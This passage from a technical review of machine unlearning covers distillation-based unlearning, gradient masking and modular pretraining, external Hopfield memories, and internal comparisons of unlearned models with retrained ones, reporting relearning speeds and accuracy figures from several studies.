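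Developers usually have no retrained reference model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models instead. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. In an arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the multiplication and division it was supposed to lose. The best teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher's student did.

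A student can still inherit whatever the teacher's outputs reveal. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that students could learn about subjects missing from their own training data in this way, though they often forgot them later. Exact memorised text seems to transfer less readily. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that a student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 examples that its teacher had memorised and a comparison model trained without a teacher had not. That paper also cites earlier work on translation in which students usually did inherit their teacher's memorised text. Distillation can therefore be relied on to keep knowledge out of the student only to the extent that the teacher suppresses it on the texts used to train the student.

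Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αβ*N*

where θ₀ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With both at 1, the student starts from random weights. A higher α made relearning slower and distillation longer, while β mattered much less. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

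UNDO worked less well when Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2 2B, which Google had pretrained. The model relearned the material more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but its score on a general exam fell by about five points, and other methods gave a similar tradeoff between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair phase, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

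A student that starts from random weights comes close to the retrained reference, because the forget set can affect it only through the teacher's outputs. Kodama and colleagues' results support this, since their distilled two-layer networks almost never recovered an erased clause. Starting from partially damaged weights gives less assurance that the knowledge is gone. In the Gemma test, α was 0.25 and there was no noise, so the student began with every old weight at three quarters of its size. Shrinking the weights removes nothing by itself, so any removal must come from the repair phase, and relearning tests alone cannot show how much of the old content that phase overwrote.

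### Confining knowledge to removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to decide during training where a network stores what it learns. It multiplies the gradients from each example by a mask, so that the example can change only chosen parts of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

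- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in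 Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changed mostly those weights. The share that leaked into the other weights was under 1% in this model and fell with model size.

They then trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much further training each model needed before it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

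| Method | Relearning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models show roughly how long the subject takes to learn for the first time. The RMU model learned it much faster than they did, while the masked model was no faster. Masking made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

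In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use a separate module for each sensitive subject, so that one model can serve users with different permissions. The output of each feed-forward layer is the sum of a core part and whichever modules are switched on. They trained models of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module off, the model resisted relearning that subject about as well as a model trained on filtered data. Modular and filtered models also behaved much alike at sizes of up to five billion weights. Serving five combinations of subjects took a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

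Removing a module subtracts its exact contribution to the sum, but the remaining network may still hold some knowledge of the subject. In the 800-million-weight models, half of the training batches on sensitive subjects also updated the core. Roland and colleagues allow this because it improves performance when the module is on, although it weakens the separation. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that training on much more data would partly recover the knowledge, even in models trained on filtered data.

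Selective gradient masking has a subtler version of the same problem. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the text on other subjects was unlabelled, so the main weights learned from it while the reserved weights were active. What the main weights learned depended on what the reserved weights already supplied, as in the linear memory with error-correcting writes. Deleting the reserved weights therefore does not give the weights that training without biology would have produced, although the relearning results suggest that little usable knowledge of biology remains.

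### An external Hopfield memory

A store outside the network allows more precise deletion, as Fountzoulas's subtraction from an explicit memory showed. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, attach a modern Hopfield network to an image model that predicts attributes such as a person's age group. They average the image model's internal activity over each person's photographs and store the result as one pattern. Given a new photograph with activity ξ, the memory returns

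ξ′ = *X* softmax(β*X*ᵀξ)

where the columns of *X* are the stored patterns and the softmax function turns their similarities to ξ into shares that add up to 1. Here β sets how strongly the memory favours the closest match.

Each pattern has its own column, unlike in Hopfield's original network, so an engineer can remove a person by deleting one column. Suppose a photograph gives three people shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the engineer deletes the first person's column, the other two shares become 0.67 and 0.33, and the memory returns a blend of the two remaining people.

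Deleting an entry from the memory does not change the image model, which learned from the same photographs before the memory was built. Fan and colleagues therefore follow each deletion with a short round of training on one photograph of the person and the retained data. This was up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining, not counting the time needed to build the memory. They state that information about the person may remain in the image model and do not guarantee complete removal. The external memory matches the retrained reference only in lacking the deleted entry, because the remaining patterns still come from a model trained on the deleted person's photographs.

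### How the wording of training text affects later unlearning

Developers can also make unlearning easier without changing the network's design. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught language models the same invented facts in different ways, then unlearned some of them by gradient ascent or by subtracting a weight difference. For each way of teaching, they measured how much retained knowledge the models lost as they forgot the unwanted facts.

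Facts taught in three paraphrases were harder to unlearn than facts taught in one wording. This fits the earlier example of a linear memory that stores one answer under three phrasings. Paraphrasing only the retained facts made unlearning easier, probably because those facts then had more support. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased everything, unlearning improved overall because the benefit of paraphrasing the retained facts outweighed the added difficulty of removing the others.

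The grouping of facts in the training text also mattered. Unlearning a person's birth date while keeping their career was difficult if the model had learned both from the same paragraph, and easier if each fact had its own sentence. Unlearning a whole paragraph was easier than unlearning part of it. A developer who expects deletion requests could therefore keep private details in separate passages.

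These experiments measured how likely the models were to complete descriptions of the facts, and did not compare the unlearned models with retrained ones. They show which facts are easier to suppress selectively, but not whether less of the knowledge remains in the model when suppression is easier. The facts were also taught by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

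### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones from the inside

For small image classifiers, it is practical to build the retrained reference and compare its internal activity with that of an unlearned model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten references from different random starts, each without one of the ten classes of pictures in a standard set. They compared the activity just before the output layer using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two networks represent the same pictures as similar to one another.

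| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Similarity to retrained models on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.63 |

All four unlearning methods look successful when judged by accuracy alone. Internally, however, SSD and POUR-P were only slightly closer to the retrained models than the original model was, and SCRUB was further away. The retrained models also differed from one another, so the right standard is the second row of the table, not a perfect score of 1.

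A low score does not prove that the forgotten class is still in the weights. Amnesiac had by far the lowest score, and its activity may only have been scrambled. But Yong and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further on a few forgotten pictures, and found that models that matched the retrained ones less closely tended to recover the class faster. They treat their test as one-sided. A model outside the range of the retrained models has failed to match them, but a model inside it may still hold traces that the test cannot detect.

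*UNO* compared how quickly image generators relearn what they have unlearned, and the results differed between datasets. A model of handwritten digits relearned the removed digit more slowly than a retrained reference model did, while a model of celebrity faces relearned faster than its reference. The faster relearning is good evidence that the faces model had retained some of what it was meant to unlearn. Slower relearning is weaker evidence that the digit was removed, because unlearning can also leave a network that learns slowly.

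*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) explains why internal differences matter even when two models give identical outputs. If further training changes only the last layer, a training step on one example changes the output for another in proportion to the inner product of the internal activity the two examples produce, which is the key overlap before normalisation. Suppose this inner product is 0.6 in an unlearned model and 0 in a retrained one. With a step size of 0.1 and an error of 1, training on the first example changes the second output by 0.06 in the unlearned model and not at all in the retrained one. The two models can keep giving identical outputs after every such step only if all these inner products match.

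They also prove that matching a retrained model can require learning something new. In their example, each input contains a simple clue to the right label and a more complex one. The complex clue is reliable for most of the data but misleading for a small group, where it is just strong enough to cancel its effect on the rest. A network trained on all the data learns only the simple clue, while one retrained without the small group comes to depend on the complex clue. Gradient ascent can take almost as long as retraining to reach the same balance between the clues, and training on random labels never reaches it. Exact subtraction in a Hopfield network avoids this difficulty.

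Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods by deleting a fifth of the training pictures and then using each network's internal activity to classify flowers. Classifiers built on the retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy, while those built on unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. Accuracy tended to be lower when more of the retrained model's features were missing. The original model, before any unlearning, was missing the fewest and reached 89.7%. A count of missing features therefore measures both damage and failure to adapt. The researchers use a separate measure for features that should have disappeared.
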